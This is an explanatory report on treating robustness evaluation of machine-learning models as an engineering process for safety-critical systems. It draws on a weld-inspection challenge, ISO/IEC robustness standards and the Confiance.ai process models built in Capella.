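# Modelling robustness evaluation of machine learning as an engineering process for safety-critical systems

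## What robustness evaluation is and why engineers write it as a process

Robustness evaluation checks whether a machine learning (ML) model maintains its performance when something disturbs its inputs or working conditions. For example, a photograph may be darker than usual, a sensor may add noise, or an attacker may alter a few pixels. Engineers call a defined change to an input a perturbation. The evaluation matters most in safety-critical systems, whose failure can cause death, injury or comparable harm. In *On Assessing ML Model Robustness*, Awadid and Robert argue that engineers should evaluate robustness before a model goes into such a system, and they describe the evaluation as an engineering process with ordered activities, decisions and a role in charge.

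### A camera that inspects welds

The carmaker Renault has to check the welding seams on its car bodies. A human operator does this for legal reasons to do with user safety, and the work takes a lot of labour. *Industrial and Trustworthy AI Challenge*, which presents a public competition on the task, describes a model that could take over part of the work. The model classifies photographs from the production line as OK (no defect), KO (a defect) or UNKNOWN, so that the operator has fewer welds to check.

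Engineers train such a model on examples instead of programming it with rules about cracks and gaps. They gather photographs already labelled with the right answer, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's numerical parameters until its answers largely match the labels. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, name this as a basic difference from conventional software, in which instructions rather than data determine behaviour.

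The engineers keep some of the photographs out of training. *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities* (Mattioli, Delaborde and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual way to divide the data. The algorithm learns from a training set, engineers tune its settings on a validation set, and they measure the finished model on a test set used for neither. Accuracy is the share of test samples that the model gets right.

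Accuracy can be very misleading. Only 500 of the 22,851 images in the competition dataset show a defective weld, so a program that always returned OK would be right 97.8% of the time and find no defects. The organisers' *ML-Trustworthy Evaluation Protocol* assigns a cost of 3,000 to a defective weld passed as OK, 30 to a sound weld flagged as defective, and 41 or 20 to an UNKNOWN, depending on whether the weld is defective or sound. Over the whole dataset, leaving aside the extra weights for particular seams, the always-OK program costs about three times as much as one that returns UNKNOWN for every image and leaves all the work to the operator.

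Even with better error costs, an average score can hide poor performance under particular conditions, and robustness evaluation addresses this second problem. Suppose a test set of 1,000 photographs includes 50 taken in poor light. A model that gets every bright photograph right and half of the dim ones wrong scores 97.5%. If a lamp over the line fails, the same model is right only half the time, no better than a coin toss. The average hides this weakness even though the test set contains evidence of it, and a test set with no dim photographs would contain no such evidence.

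Mattioli and colleagues point out that a model can be accurate without being robust, and give the example of one that has memorised its training data and fails on anything new. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) emphasises another cause of poor robustness, distribution shift, which is a mismatch between the training data and the data that arrive after deployment. Training also tends to achieve a low overall error rate by sacrificing performance on rare cases, so the error rate rises if those cases become common.

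The organisers defined the weld model's domain of use, which engineers often call the operational design domain, as the range of inputs and conditions for which they intend the model. Image luminosity runs from 60 to 140 lumens, the seam may be angled up to 10 degrees either way, the part may shift by 5 millimetres, and vibration of the line may blur the image to varying degrees. The model must give the right answer everywhere in this domain and should output UNKNOWN outside it.

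Models built for the same task can differ considerably in robustness. *Can artificial intelligence models be trusted?*, from the French research institute CEA-List, describes a test of 45 neural networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, a case that Airbus supplied. If another aircraft approaches at the mirror-image angle, the network should choose the mirror-image manoeuvre. Forty-two of the networks were more than 95% stable under this test, and the other three were only 60% to 70% stable. The benchmark *RobustMAD* (2026) tests a model on the same questions about industrial defects, first with high-quality images and then with motion blur or low light, which it describes as typical of moving assembly lines.

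### What critical-systems engineering expects of a check

An engineer could dim a dozen weld photographs on a laptop, see that the model still classifies them correctly, and report that it copes with poor light. In critical-systems engineering, this would be very weak evidence, because the engineer has not established how dark the photographs were, which version of the model was tested, who decided that a dozen was enough, or whether a colleague could get the same result next month.

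To answer such questions, engineers want a requirement written before the test (the next section covers its exact form), a procedure that another person can repeat, someone responsible for carrying it out, and a record of the result. In the process the National Academies describe, engineers identify hazards, assess the risk of each, specify safety requirements and how to test every safety measure, build the system, verify and validate it, and document every later change, including maintenance. The people who verify and validate the system should be a separate team from those who wrote the requirements and built it. With ML, the checking team also sets its own data requirements and collects its own test data.

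Traceability connects these parts of the process through recorded links that a reader can follow in both directions. For the weld model, the links might run from a hazard (a weak weld leaves the factory) to a requirement on missed defects in dim light, then to the test of that requirement, its result, and the exact model and dataset that produced it. If someone retrains the model, engineers can use the links to find which results no longer apply.

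The competition's own documents show how easily such a link breaks. The published domain of use allows rotations of up to 10 degrees, but the evaluation protocol applies rotations of up to 30, although the perturbations are meant to stay within the domain. The domain allows the part to shift by about 100 pixels, while the protocol stops at 20. The organisers set the lighting limits for the test by eye, at the point where the weld becomes too dark or too bright to see, so the protocol does not show how the darkest test image relates to the stated 60 lumens. They may have revised the domain between one document and the other. These discrepancies do little harm in a competition, but a safety assessor with only these two documents could not tell whether the test covered the domain of use.

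Verification is confirmation, through objective evidence, that a system fulfils its specified requirements. SEBoK's *Verification (glossary)*, part of an online reference work for systems engineers, condenses this to "The system was built right." SEBoK's *System Verification* applies the term to any activity and whatever that activity produces, so engineers can verify a trained model on its own, before the whole system is finished. Validation is confirmation that the system meets the needs of its intended use in its intended environment, which SEBoK's *Validation (glossary)* shortens to "The right system was built." If the weld model passes every test down to 60 lumens but the light in the real factory sometimes falls to 40, verification succeeds but validation fails, because the requirement was wrong for that factory.

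Assurance means giving other people good grounds for confidence that a system has some property, such as safety. The international standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), bases assurance on claims that engineers support with argument and evidence. A robustness result is one piece of such evidence, and a later section explains how it is used in the structured argument known as an assurance case.

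### Two engineering cultures

Systems engineers already have written processes for nearly everything they do. ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288, *Systems and software engineering* (2023), sets out thirty life-cycle processes, from acquiring a system to disposing of it, with verification and validation as separate processes. Industries add their own standards, such as DO-178C for aircraft software and ISO 26262 for road vehicles. Delseny and colleagues stress that engineers, regulators and specialists developed these carefully, step by step and by consensus. They want ML practices to be developed the same way, and to come from the ML field itself.

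In their 2024 paper *MBSE to Support Engineering of Trustworthy AI-Based Critical Systems*, Awadid, Robert and Langlois found no detailed step-by-step guide for developing a critical system that contains ML. (MBSE is model-based systems engineering, which uses linked models to describe a system.) One reason they gave was that systems engineering and ML engineering are separate fields with different cultures and weak connections between them. The other was that nobody had yet formally described ML engineering processes, partly because the technology was changing so fast. Standards bodies were working on drafts, but Awadid and colleagues expected these to remain generic and wanted a guide that engineers could follow task by task.

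Systems engineers and ML engineers also use the word "validation" differently. For systems engineers, validation means checking whether the system suits its real use, while ML engineers use a "validation set" of data to tune a model during its design. Mattioli and colleagues observe that this tuning has few links to the operational constraints in the specification. If an ML engineer reports that "validation is complete", a systems engineer could therefore wrongly conclude that the system has been checked for its real use.

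Machine learning also makes older engineering methods harder to apply. In conventional software, an engineer can trace a requirement to the code that implements it and the test that exercises it. A trained model has no line of code for finding defects in dim light, only parameters learned from examples. According to Mattioli and colleagues, using training data in place of a traditional design process disrupts the usual route from requirements to tests. Engineers therefore rely heavily on what they can show by evaluating the finished model.

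Many methods for evaluating robustness exist, but Awadid and Robert find that their inventors treat the task as purely technical and write for ML algorithm engineers, the specialists who design and train models. A system engineer who has to decide whether the weld model can go on the line, or a data engineer who has to supply the test images, gets little help from a paper on bounding a network's output. Neither learns from it when the evaluation should take place, what they need to provide, or what to do if the model narrowly fails. A process model supplies this information in a structured description of the activities, their order, what passes between them, and who performs them.

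There is a reasonable case for caring less about process. Mattioli and colleagues themselves argue that certification standards should not impose a particular model or training technique, and should concentrate on the properties the finished model must have, including robustness. They also describe a US Federal Aviation Administration initiative that reduced certification to three "overarching properties": the intended functions are right, the implementation performs them correctly, and anything extra does no unacceptable harm. They judge these too abstract to apply until someone refines them. An evaluation process fits this outlook fairly well, since it leaves the design of the model open and fixes only how people show that it has the required property. However, a team can follow every step faithfully and still run a poor check, for example by using a dimming effect that looks nothing like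 a failing lamp.

The fullest published attempt to write robustness evaluation as a process comes from Confiance.ai, a research programme that the French state and French industry started in 2021. It receives public money from the national investment plan France 2030 and brings together companies and research centres from several industries. Renault supplied the weld case and Airbus the collision-avoidance case, while engineers from Thales and the research institutes SystemX and Saint Exupéry worked on the process models. The programme aims to produce an end-to-end method for engineering critical systems that use ML, from specification to operation, and software to support it. Robustness evaluation is one part of this work. The work now continues through the European Trustworthy AI Foundation, which sponsored the weld competition, according to IRT SystemX's *Kick-off of the Welding Quality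 Detection Challenge Confiance.ai* (2025). The French government presents the foundation as a way to take the programme abroad, with partner organisations in Germany, Norway, Greece, Britain, Canada and the United States.

### Process, method, tool and metric

As a process, robustness evaluation covers who does what, in what order, with what inputs, and what they decide at the end. People often use the term more narrowly, to mean a piece of software or a score. In the process Awadid and Robert describe, the ML algorithm engineer gathers the inputs, chooses a tool, applies the perturbation, compares the model's behaviour with its nominal behaviour (what it does on the undisturbed test data), and reports whether the difference is acceptable.

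A method is a way of carrying out one of those steps. To get darker photographs of welds, an engineer might multiply the brightness of every pixel by 0.6, darken the shadows more than the highlights, or take new photographs in the factory with a lamp switched off. All three produce darker images, but a model may work on one kind and fail on another, so the engineer has to record which method they used.

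A tool is software that carries out methods. Within Confiance.ai, CEA-List developed AIMOS, a tool that generates images of varying focus and exposure and measures how stable a model's answers are across them. In Renault's case, it was used to rank several weld-inspection models by stability. The disturbances stayed within acceptable limits that somebody, not the software, had set beforehand. Awadid and Robert list seven software components separately from the process, which includes choosing a suitable one as an activity, so an organisation can replace a tool without rewriting the process.

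A metric is the quantity that the engineer computes from the model's answers. The weld competition first used precision, the share of the model's positive answers that are correct, which does not account for positives the model missed. In June 2025, after a warm-up round, the organisers changed to the F-beta score, which also accounts for them. For each kind of perturbation, they compute the metric at increasing intensities and combine the results into one figure, the area under the curve.

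Such a figure is useful for ranking competitors, but it can hide a failure that a safety engineer needs to know about. Suppose two models are tested at five levels of dimming, with a simple average standing in for the area. One model scores 0.9 at every level. The other scores 1.0 at the first four and 0.5 at the darkest, so both average 0.9. If the requirement is at least 0.85 at every level, the first model passes and the second fails, but their averages don't show this.

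## What a robustness requirement must state

Awadid and Robert's process can begin only once the robustness requirement states the largest tolerable deviation in the model's behaviour at a given intensity of perturbation. For the weld model in dim light, the requirement must state how dim the light may get and how much worse the model may perform there. Without that limit, an engineer can measure a drop in performance but can't decide whether it is acceptable.

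ISO/IEC 24029 is a series on the robustness of neural networks from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. Part 1, an overview, defines robustness as the ability of a system to maintain its performance "under any circumstances" (ISO/IEC, 2021). Nobody can test a model in every circumstance, so the workflow in Part 1 starts with specific goals and metrics, which stakeholders can approve before testing. Part 1 also gives an example of a bad goal, that a network should be robust to inputs dissimilar to its training data. A network could meet this goal completely for some dissimilar inputs and fail completely for others.

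### The parts of a requirement

Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024), in *Machine Learning Robustness*, make the definition testable by specifying a domain of potential changes to the input and a tolerated loss of performance. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, ask what must remain stable and against what. In practice, an engineer needs six pieces of information. The example below uses the weld competition's domain of use, but the other figures are invented.

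| Part | What the engineers state | Example for the weld model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Domain of use | The inputs and conditions for which they intend the model | Luminosity from 60 to 140 lumens, seam angle up to 10 degrees either way |
| Perturbation type | The change, and how to produce it | Dimming, by multiplying the brightness of every pixel by the same factor |
| Intensity | The strength of the change on a stated scale | From 100 lumens down to 60, in steps of 10 |
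| Measure of behaviour | What they compute from the model's answers | Recall, the share of defective welds that the model labels KO |
| Tolerance | The largest acceptable deviation at each intensity | A drop of 0.02 down to 80 lumens, and of 0.05 below that |
| Share of cases | How much of the domain must meet the tolerance | Every type of seam, taken separately |

Part 2 of the series, on mathematical proof, requires clearly defined attributes for the domain (ISO/IEC, 2023). One of its examples is a face-recognition system that needs faces of at least 40 by 40 pixels, typically with more than 70% of the face visible. An engineer can check whether a photograph meets those conditions, which would be impossible if the domain were "clear pictures of faces".

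The perturbation type should connect a physical cause to a change in the data. For cameras, the tools that Awadid and Robert list represent electrical interference with one kind of noise and heat with another, vibration with motion blur, and a failing sensor with missing columns of pixels. A system engineer can then judge whether the cause is realistic, and the ML engineer knows which transformation to apply.

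The right measure depends on which errors matter. Tamponi and colleagues compare a filter that selects safe videos for children with a system that detects shoplifters. The filter needs high precision, because showing a harmful video is worse than leaving out a harmless one. A shop may prefer high recall and accept false alarms. For welds, recall is a natural choice, but the engineers still have to decide how to count a defective weld that the model labels UNKNOWN. The model has not recognised the defect, but the operator will look at the weld and may find it.

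Tolerance also depends on what the model is used for. Ben Braiek and Khomh expect a much lower tolerance for a model that supports clinical decisions than for a spam filter.

### The requirement as a formula

Let P(0) be the model's performance on the clean test data, P(s) its performance on the same data perturbed at intensity s, and τ(s) the tolerance at that intensity. The model meets the requirement if

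P(0) − P(s) ≤ τ(s)

for every intensity s in the stated range.

Suppose the weld model has a recall of 0.98 on clean photographs, 0.97 at 80 lumens and 0.92 at 60. The drop at 80 lumens is 0.01, within the tolerance of 0.02. At 60 lumens it is 0.06, which exceeds the tolerance of 0.05, so the model fails. (These scores come from a finite set of photographs, and a later section deals with the resulting sampling error.)

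The formula limits only the change in performance. The program that always returns OK therefore passes at every intensity, because its recall is zero in any light and never drops. Ben Braiek and Khomh treat good performance on ordinary data as necessary but not sufficient for robustness. A requirement should therefore state a minimum level of performance, such as a recall of at least 0.97 on clean photographs, as well as a maximum drop.

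Subtraction is one of several ways to compare the two scores. Ben Braiek and Khomh describe a robustness score that divides perturbed accuracy by clean accuracy, so a value close to 1 means little loss. Consider two models whose recall falls by the same 0.05, from 0.98 to 0.93 and from 0.60 to 0.55. Dividing makes the first model look better, with 0.95 against 0.92. The first model looks much worse if we compare the proportional increase in missed defects, because its misses rise from 20 to 70 per 1,000 defective welds, while the second model's rise from 400 to 450. A factory would still prefer the first model, which misses far fewer defects in both conditions. I would keep the subtraction, which is easy to check, and add a minimum for P(s) at each intensity.

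When a model returns a number instead of a class, an average can hide large errors on a few inputs. Suppose a model locates a seam in 1,000 photographs, and blur leaves 980 of its answers unchanged but moves the other 20 by 5 millimetres. The average deviation is only 0.1 millimetres. A requirement can prevent this by applying the tolerance to each photograph and stating the share that must meet it. If at least 99% of the answers must move by no more than 0.5 millimetres, this model fails, because only 98% do.

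### Robustness around a single input

The formula describes performance over a whole test set. Engineers can also ask how far they can change one particular photograph before the model's answer changes. Delseny and colleagues define this property, local robustness, as follows. A network f is locally robust at an input x, within radius δ, if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ such that ‖x − x′‖ < δ.

The expression ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the two inputs, and a norm is the rule for computing it. With the maximum norm, the distance between two images is the largest change in any single pixel. With the Euclidean norm, it is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. In a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 255, brightening every pixel by 2 levels gives a Euclidean distance of 200, and so does brightening one pixel by 200 levels. Under the maximum norm,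 the distances are 2 and 200. A robustness requirement must therefore state the norm along with the radius.

Delseny and colleagues stress that the analyst chooses such a distance, and that good ones are very hard to design for complex inputs such as images. Turning a weld photograph by a few degrees barely changes what a person sees, but it shifts every edge and so changes many pixels a great deal. For such cases the engineer can use a physical quantity, such as the angle of rotation, instead of a pixel distance. ISO/IEC's Part 2 gives the example of a network that must still classify a photograph of a car as a car after any rotation of up to 5 degrees.

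To compare models, engineers have to combine the results for many inputs. The table below gives invented results for two models on four welds. Each entry is the largest radius, in grey levels under the maximum norm, within which the model's answer stays the same.

| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weld 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Weld 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Weld 3 | 5 | 9 |
| Weld 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Share of welds robust at radius 3 | 100% | 75% |
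| Share of welds robust at radius 7 | 0% | 75% |
| Largest radius at which all welds are robust | 4 | 1 |
| Mean of the largest radii | 5 | 7 |

Model A ranks higher if the criterion is the largest radius at which every weld is robust, and Model B ranks higher if it is the mean robust radius. If the criterion is the share of welds that are robust at a fixed radius, the ranking depends on the radius chosen, with A higher at radius 3 and B higher at radius 7.

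For a safety requirement, the share of samples that are robust at a fixed radius is usually the most useful measure, provided the engineers can justify the radius from a disturbance they expect. If sensor noise can alter a pixel by up to 3 levels, only Model A withstands it on all four welds. The mean doesn't reveal Model B's weakness on weld 1 because its margins on the other welds are large. The largest radius at which all samples are robust is the strictest criterion, but a single odd or badly labelled photograph can determine it.

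Part 2 distinguishes closed questions, such as whether the variation stays under a threshold, from open ones, such as how large the stable region is. Engineers can use the share at a fixed radius directly in a requirement because it corresponds to a closed question. The mean radius corresponds to an open question, so they would need to set a limit on it before they could use it to accept or reject a model.

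These figures describe only the sampled welds. ISO/IEC notes in Part 2 that a local guarantee does not extend to other samples, whereas a global property holds for all inputs. Global properties are easier to write when each input has a clear meaning, as in aircraft collision avoidance, than for images, where a single pixel means little by itself. Delseny and colleagues use "global" differently, for the combined effect of several deviations, including changes to the model's design. Even a local guarantee requires proof, because the neighbourhood of one image contains too many variants to test them all. A later section covers proof methods.

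### What the output should do

So far, this report has called a model robust if its answer or score stays about the same. This isn't always the right behaviour, and the ISO/IEC series describes four properties that engineers can specify.

Stability is the extent to which the output stays the same when the input changes. The weld model is stable under slight blur if it returns the same label for the sharp and the blurred photograph. In Part 2, ISO/IEC advises against using a stability property on a domain where the expected behaviour is irregular. In such a domain, a tiny change in the input should often change the output, so there is no reason to require the output to stay the same.

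Sensitivity concerns how much the output varies, but the standards use the word inconsistently. Part 2 defines it as the extent to which the output changes with the input. A note in the published text contradicts this by stating that a more sensitive network is less likely to change its output when the input change is informative. The note is probably a slip, since the 2022 draft of Part 2 stated the opposite. The draft of Part 3, on statistical methods (ISO/IEC, 2025), describes sensitivity as the ability to keep outputs within a certain neighbourhood, or as the variation in the model's confidence. "The model shall have low sensitivity" is therefore a poor requirement, and "its confidence shall change by no more than 0.1 under this blur" is much clearer.

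Relevance is the relative importance of each part of the input to the output. An engineer might use software to highlight the pixels that most influence the weld model's output, then check that they lie on the seam rather than on a label in the background. According to the draft of Part 3, such an analysis covers one input at a time and relies on subjective human interpretation, so generalising from it can amplify the interpreter's bias.

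Reachability concerns whether a system that acts repeatedly on a network's output can reach a specified set of states, such as a collision. In an aircraft, each manoeuvre changes the position from which the network computes the next one, so small errors can add up. Sampling can miss the rare sequences that end in a collision. The draft therefore recommends statistical methods for reachability only if the output space is small enough and the engineers test enough sequences.

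### Inside and outside the domain of use

The draft of Part 3 also separates in-domain robustness, which concerns unusual conditions within the intended domain, from out-of-distribution (OOD) robustness, which concerns inputs or conditions that typically fall outside it. One of the draft's examples is a speech recogniser designed for German as spoken in Germany. Using a poor microphone tests its in-domain robustness, and using a speaker of Austrian German tests its OOD robustness. Users can learn from the OOD test what to expect with Austrian speakers, even though the system wasn't designed for them.

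For the weld model, a photograph at 65 lumens is in the domain and one at 40 lumens is outside it. The two need different requirements, because the right output outside the domain is always UNKNOWN. The engineers could check how well the model detects photographs outside the domain by measuring the share it labels UNKNOWN. This fits the draft, which lets an organisation achieve robustness by detecting an abnormal input and handing control to an operator.

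The boundary is less clear when each input is ordinary but the proportions change. In another of the draft's examples, men make up half the speakers in the intended domain but 80% in use. The draft treats this as an OOD concern, although it also discusses distribution shifts under in-domain robustness. Engineers can avoid the confusion by writing down the change itself, for example that a certain seam type rises from 10% to 40% of production.

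### Thresholds before the assessment

Suppose a team measures a drop of 0.06 at 60 lumens and only then decides that 0.07 is acceptable. Its report would look the same as one from a team that had set the limit in advance, but it would be much weaker evidence. ISO/IEC's draft of Part 3 requires an organisation to set the threshold before the assessment and to justify its choice in the documentation. The threshold should reflect the task, domain, particular use and existing good practice. The draft sets no numerical values.

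The rule covers three kinds of measurement: the drop in performance (as in the formula above), the percentage of individual tests that the model fails, and the estimated probability that a perturbation will violate the robustness property. For the third, the threshold is a critical probability. Under the draft, the model is robust if the result is below the threshold. Awadid and Robert also accept a result equal to the threshold, so a requirement should state whether an equal result passes.

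The draft advises organisations to use two other measures only to compare models, and not to use either result in isolation as an absolute assessment. One is a separability metric, which estimates a lower bound on the smallest perturbation that would change the network's decision. The other measures the curvature of the surface that the network's outputs form, on the theory that networks with simpler surfaces are more robust. If Model A has a lower curvature than Model B, a factory has a reason to look at A first, but it can't work out from the curvature how many defects A will miss when a lamp fails.

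The same caution applies to some popular benchmark scores. Ben Braiek and Khomh describe corruption-error measures that compare a model's errors with those of AlexNet, an older image classifier, averaged over several kinds of image damage at five levels of severity. A model could make half as many errors as AlexNet and still make far too many for a weld line.

Under the draft, the organisation should normally set thresholds at inception, the first stage of the life cycle. If it does not, it must set them during design and development, taking into account a baseline evaluation of performance. This flexibility is sensible because the organisation may not know at the start what a model can achieve, but it also creates a temptation to set the limit just above the drop the current model shows. The main safeguard is the written justification, which should explain why the factory can accept the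 permitted drop, as well as why the model can stay within it.

In the Part 1 workflow, a team whose model misses its objectives can return to an earlier step and add goals or modify metrics. Changing the metric is reasonable if the first one was wrong for the task. But if the team changes it because the model failed, the record should include the failed result and the reason for the change. The way a team divides its test data can also distort a result, so the draft of Part 3 requires a justification for any breakdown into regions and a separate check of each part of the domain against its threshold.

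### Cases that strain the definitions

Some perturbations change the right answer. If an engineer darkens a photograph until nobody can see the crack, the model should stop returning KO and return UNKNOWN, but a stability test would count that change as a failure. In other cases the output should change in a set pattern, as with the mirror-image manoeuvres of the collision-avoidance networks. The draft of Part 3 has a similar example from text analysis, in which adding a positive phrase to a review should not lower the model's confidence that the review is positive by more than a threshold. The requirement should therefore state the expected output for each perturbation and the intensity at which the expected output changes.

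A model can also be stable but wrong. Suppose weld 4 in the earlier table is defective and Model B labels it OK. B keeps this answer over the largest radius in the table. This counts as a success under the definition of local robustness, which compares the new output with the old one and not with the truth. If we give the misclassified weld a radius of zero, B's mean radius falls from 7 to 4.5, below A's 5. For a safety-critical system, engineers should count a sample as robust only if the original answer is also correct.

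Perturbations often occur together. A failing lamp darkens the image, and if the camera compensates with a longer exposure, the vibration of the line causes more blur. The model's recall might fall by 0.03 under dimming alone, 0.03 under blur alone, and 0.20 under both. Setting a separate tolerance for each perturbation doesn't rule this out. The draft requires organisations to examine each perturbation separately wherever possible and also to test "meaningful combinations", but it doesn't define that phrase.

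Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. With five perturbation types, each either absent or at one of five intensities, there are 7,776 conditions. Testing two types at a time leaves 250 combined conditions. The engineers can reduce the number further by testing only combinations with a common cause, such as dimming and blur here. They should give the tolerance for each combination.

The hardest case is a condition that nobody listed, such as an oily film on the lens or a new steel that reflects more light. The model may satisfy every requirement and still fail the first time that condition occurs.

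### How engineers find the perturbations

Delseny and colleagues object more generally that conventional practice in critical software assesses robustness against a specification, but people often choose ML because they can't fully specify the task. For example, nobody can completely describe what a pedestrian looks like in an image, so nobody can define every abnormal image of one. Delseny and colleagues consider it difficult, and often impractical or impossible, to specify the types of perturbation. Random testing doesn't avoid the problem, because people still have to choose the range of random changes. Tamponi and colleagues likewise find no unambiguous way to define the relevant perturbations, because perturbations have many sources and the environment may be unpredictable.

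I think this objection is right about completeness, but it doesn't make a requirement useless. Engineers can still test dimming down to 60 lumens and learn something about lamps, even if they learn nothing about oil. The written list also lets an assessor see that oil is missing. But the engineers can't claim that the model is robust in general.

The draft of Part 3 describes two ways to build the list. In the top-down approach, engineers start from the intended domain and break it into parts. For an autonomous vehicle, they might divide environmental conditions into weather, lighting and road conditions. For the weld line, they could start with the lamp, the camera and the car body, and ask how each can vary or fail. The camera might lose focus, vibrate or develop dead pixels. Engineers can do this before any model exists. The draft recommends doing it at inception, along with formally describing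 and justifying each type of challenge, its variability and its intensity. However, this approach can miss causes that engineers don't think to look for.

In the bottom-up approach, engineers start from real data, including failures in the field, and look for kinds of perturbation they had not known about, such as the oily lens. This requires data from realistic use, and in a safety-critical system it would be dangerous to get that data by waiting for accidents. A factory can reduce the danger by running the model for a while alongside the operator, who still inspects every weld, and examining the cases where the two disagree.

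Engineers can also use artificial changes to simulate conditions they cannot predict or collect data on. Ben Braiek and Khomh give the example of replacing part of a traffic-sign image with white pixels to imitate snow. They recommend such substitutes for comparing models, a more modest use than accepting one for service. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) recommends that auditors use several kinds of defined stress, including perturbations, adversarial examples and data shifts, and add complementary test methods where one method is insufficient.

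The engineers then have to add each discovery to the requirement. If the draft's rules apply and the engineers identify a new risk during design and development, they must define and justify a new threshold. For the more reflective steel, they would add surface reflectance to the domain of use, choose a way to simulate or photograph it, set the intensities, and, before running the test, decide how much loss of recall they would accept.

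## How activities, exchanges and roles are modelled

The person who runs a robustness test needs the largest acceptable drop in recall from the system engineer who set it, as well as the right version of the model, the right photographs, and a way to convert lumens into pixel brightness. A process model records these hand-overs as exchange items, things that one activity produces and another uses, such as a dataset or a report. It also records the role responsible for each activity, such as data engineer, and the points where someone decides what to do next.

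### Four checks on a small process

The table below describes an invented process for the weld model, with some deliberate faults. The domain of use, the factory photographs and the training data come from outside the process.

| Activity | Role | Needs | Produces |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Write the robustness requirement | System engineer | Domain of use | Robustness requirement |
| Prepare the test data | Data engineer | Domain of use, factory photographs | Test dataset, lighting log |
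| Train the model | ML algorithm engineer | Training data | Trained model |
| Run the test | ML algorithm engineer | Robustness requirement, test dataset, trained model, brightness calibration | Test results |
| Decide whether the model passes | (none) | Robustness requirement, test results | Robustness report |

An engineer can find three faults in this table without knowing anything about neural networks. The test needs a brightness calibration, which relates lumens to pixel values, but no activity produces one. Nobody is responsible for deciding whether the model passes. The data engineer keeps a lighting log that no other activity uses. The log may be wasted effort, or someone may need it to produce the missing calibration, in which case the engineers should add an activity that does this. No activity uses the robustness report either, but this is fine if it goes to someone outside the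 process, such as a safety engineer.

The fourth check traces the effects of a change. If the data engineer replaces the test dataset, the team has to run the test again, decide again and write a new report, but the requirement and the trained model remain valid. If the factory extends the domain of use from 60 lumens down to 50, the links from the domain lead to the requirement, the test data and everything that depends on them, but not to the model. The team should probably add darker photographs to the training data too, but engineers can't trace this from the table because nobody recorded a link between the domain and the training data.

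*Capturing Dependencies within Machine Learning via a Formal Process Model* (Ritz, Phan et al., 2022) expresses this reasoning mathematically. It models a process as a set of elements, each either an activity or an artifact (the paper's word for an exchange item). For an element e, pre(e) is the set of elements that e needs, and post(e) is the set of elements that need e. If e is "run the test", pre(e) contains the four items in the "Needs" column, and post(e) contains only the test results.

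At each time step, every element is inactive, active or done. An element can be active only if everything in pre(e) is active or done. A team may reopen any element, but it must then also reopen everything in post(e). This rule applies repeatedly, so a team that reopens the test dataset must also reopen the test, the results, the decision and the report.

Engineers can then compare a project's history with the process, and add rules of their own in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what is true at each moment. One such rule would be useful here. Ritz and colleagues let an activity start while its inputs are still changing, which suits the trial and error of ML development. This is too loose for a safety test, because someone could alter the photographs halfway through. A stricter rule is

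□ (active(run the test) → done(test dataset)),

where □ means "at every time step" and the arrow means "if … then". The team would need the same rule for the trained model and the requirement.

### The workbench as the system

Confiance.ai's process has the same basic elements, but Awadid and colleagues modelled them by adapting Arcadia, a systems engineering method intended for designing products, and Capella, the open-source modelling tool that supports it. They did this because they wanted both to describe the engineers' work and to design the Trustworthiness Environment, a software workbench that brings together the programme's tools.

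Arcadia describes a product from four perspectives. In the first, Operational Analysis, engineers temporarily set aside their ideas about the solution and study the users, their goals and their needs (Voirin, *Arcadia Q&A*, 2023). The users of a car's braking system would be drivers, but the users of Confiance.ai's workbench are the engineers who build and evaluate ML models, so its Operational Analysis describes engineering work.

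The next table defines each perspective in the adapted method, with invented examples for a test in dim light. AIMOS is CEA-List's image-testing tool.

| Arcadia perspective | What it describes here | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operational Analysis | The engineering processes that the workbench must support | An ML algorithm engineer tests the weld model on darker photographs |
| System Analysis | The services that the workbench provides | Making darker copies of a set of images |
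| Logical Architecture | The abstract resources behind those services | An image-perturbation component |
| Physical Architecture | The concrete resources, mainly software tools | AIMOS |

The main advantage of this approach is the links between the rows. If CEA-List withdrew AIMOS, an engineer could follow the links upwards to find every activity that had lost its tool. However, by 2024 Awadid and colleagues had concentrated on the Operational Analysis and left the other three perspectives to future work, although the programme was already assembling the software.

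### Concepts and Capella objects

Awadid and colleagues first defined their concepts without reference to any tool. This produced a meta-model, which defines the kinds of element a process model may contain and how they may relate. They then matched each concept to an object in Capella.

| Concept in the meta-model | Capella object | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Engineering process | Operational process | A piece of work made up of several activities |
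| Engineering activity | Operational activity | A unit of work, defined once |
| Engineering role | Role | The function responsible for activities |
| Engineering exchange | Operational interaction | Something that can pass between two activities |
| Process activity | Operational process involvement (of an operational activity) | The use of an activity in a particular process |
| Process sequence flow | Sequence link | The order of activities in that process |
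| Process item flow | Operational process involvement link | The use of an exchange in that process |

The meta-model separates an activity from its use in a process. Engineers can define "run the test" once and use it in separate processes for new and retrained models. They can reuse exchanges in the same way. Voirin explains that the data flow in an Arcadia model contains every possible exchange, while each process uses only some of them.

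The meta-model also separates the order of activities from the items that pass between them. Voirin gives the example of a garage, where a mechanic may change the oil before or after the coolant, depending on whether the engine is hot or cold. A diagram that fixed the order would omit the engine's temperature, which is the input that determines it. In the weld process, the team can train the model before or after preparing the test data, because neither activity needs the other's output, but it needs both the model and the data to run the test.

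A sequence link can be a warning sign if no item passes between the steps it connects. Voirin points out that if two functions run on separate processors and nothing passes between them, the system cannot enforce their order. The same problem arises between people. A diagram may place the data engineer's work before the ML algorithm engineer's, but if the data engineer hands nothing over, the ML algorithm engineer can't tell when to start.

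Capella restricted how Awadid and colleagues could implement these concepts and the relationships between them, so the programme commissioned a plug-in to extend it. They had expected to need an extension with any tool, and had chosen Capella partly because it was open enough to adapt. They don't list the restrictions, which makes it hard for another organisation to judge how much of the model would work in standard Capella. Obeo's *Modeling Verification & Validation requirements in Capella using Assurance Cases* describes a separate add-on that IRT SystemX uses for assurance cases.

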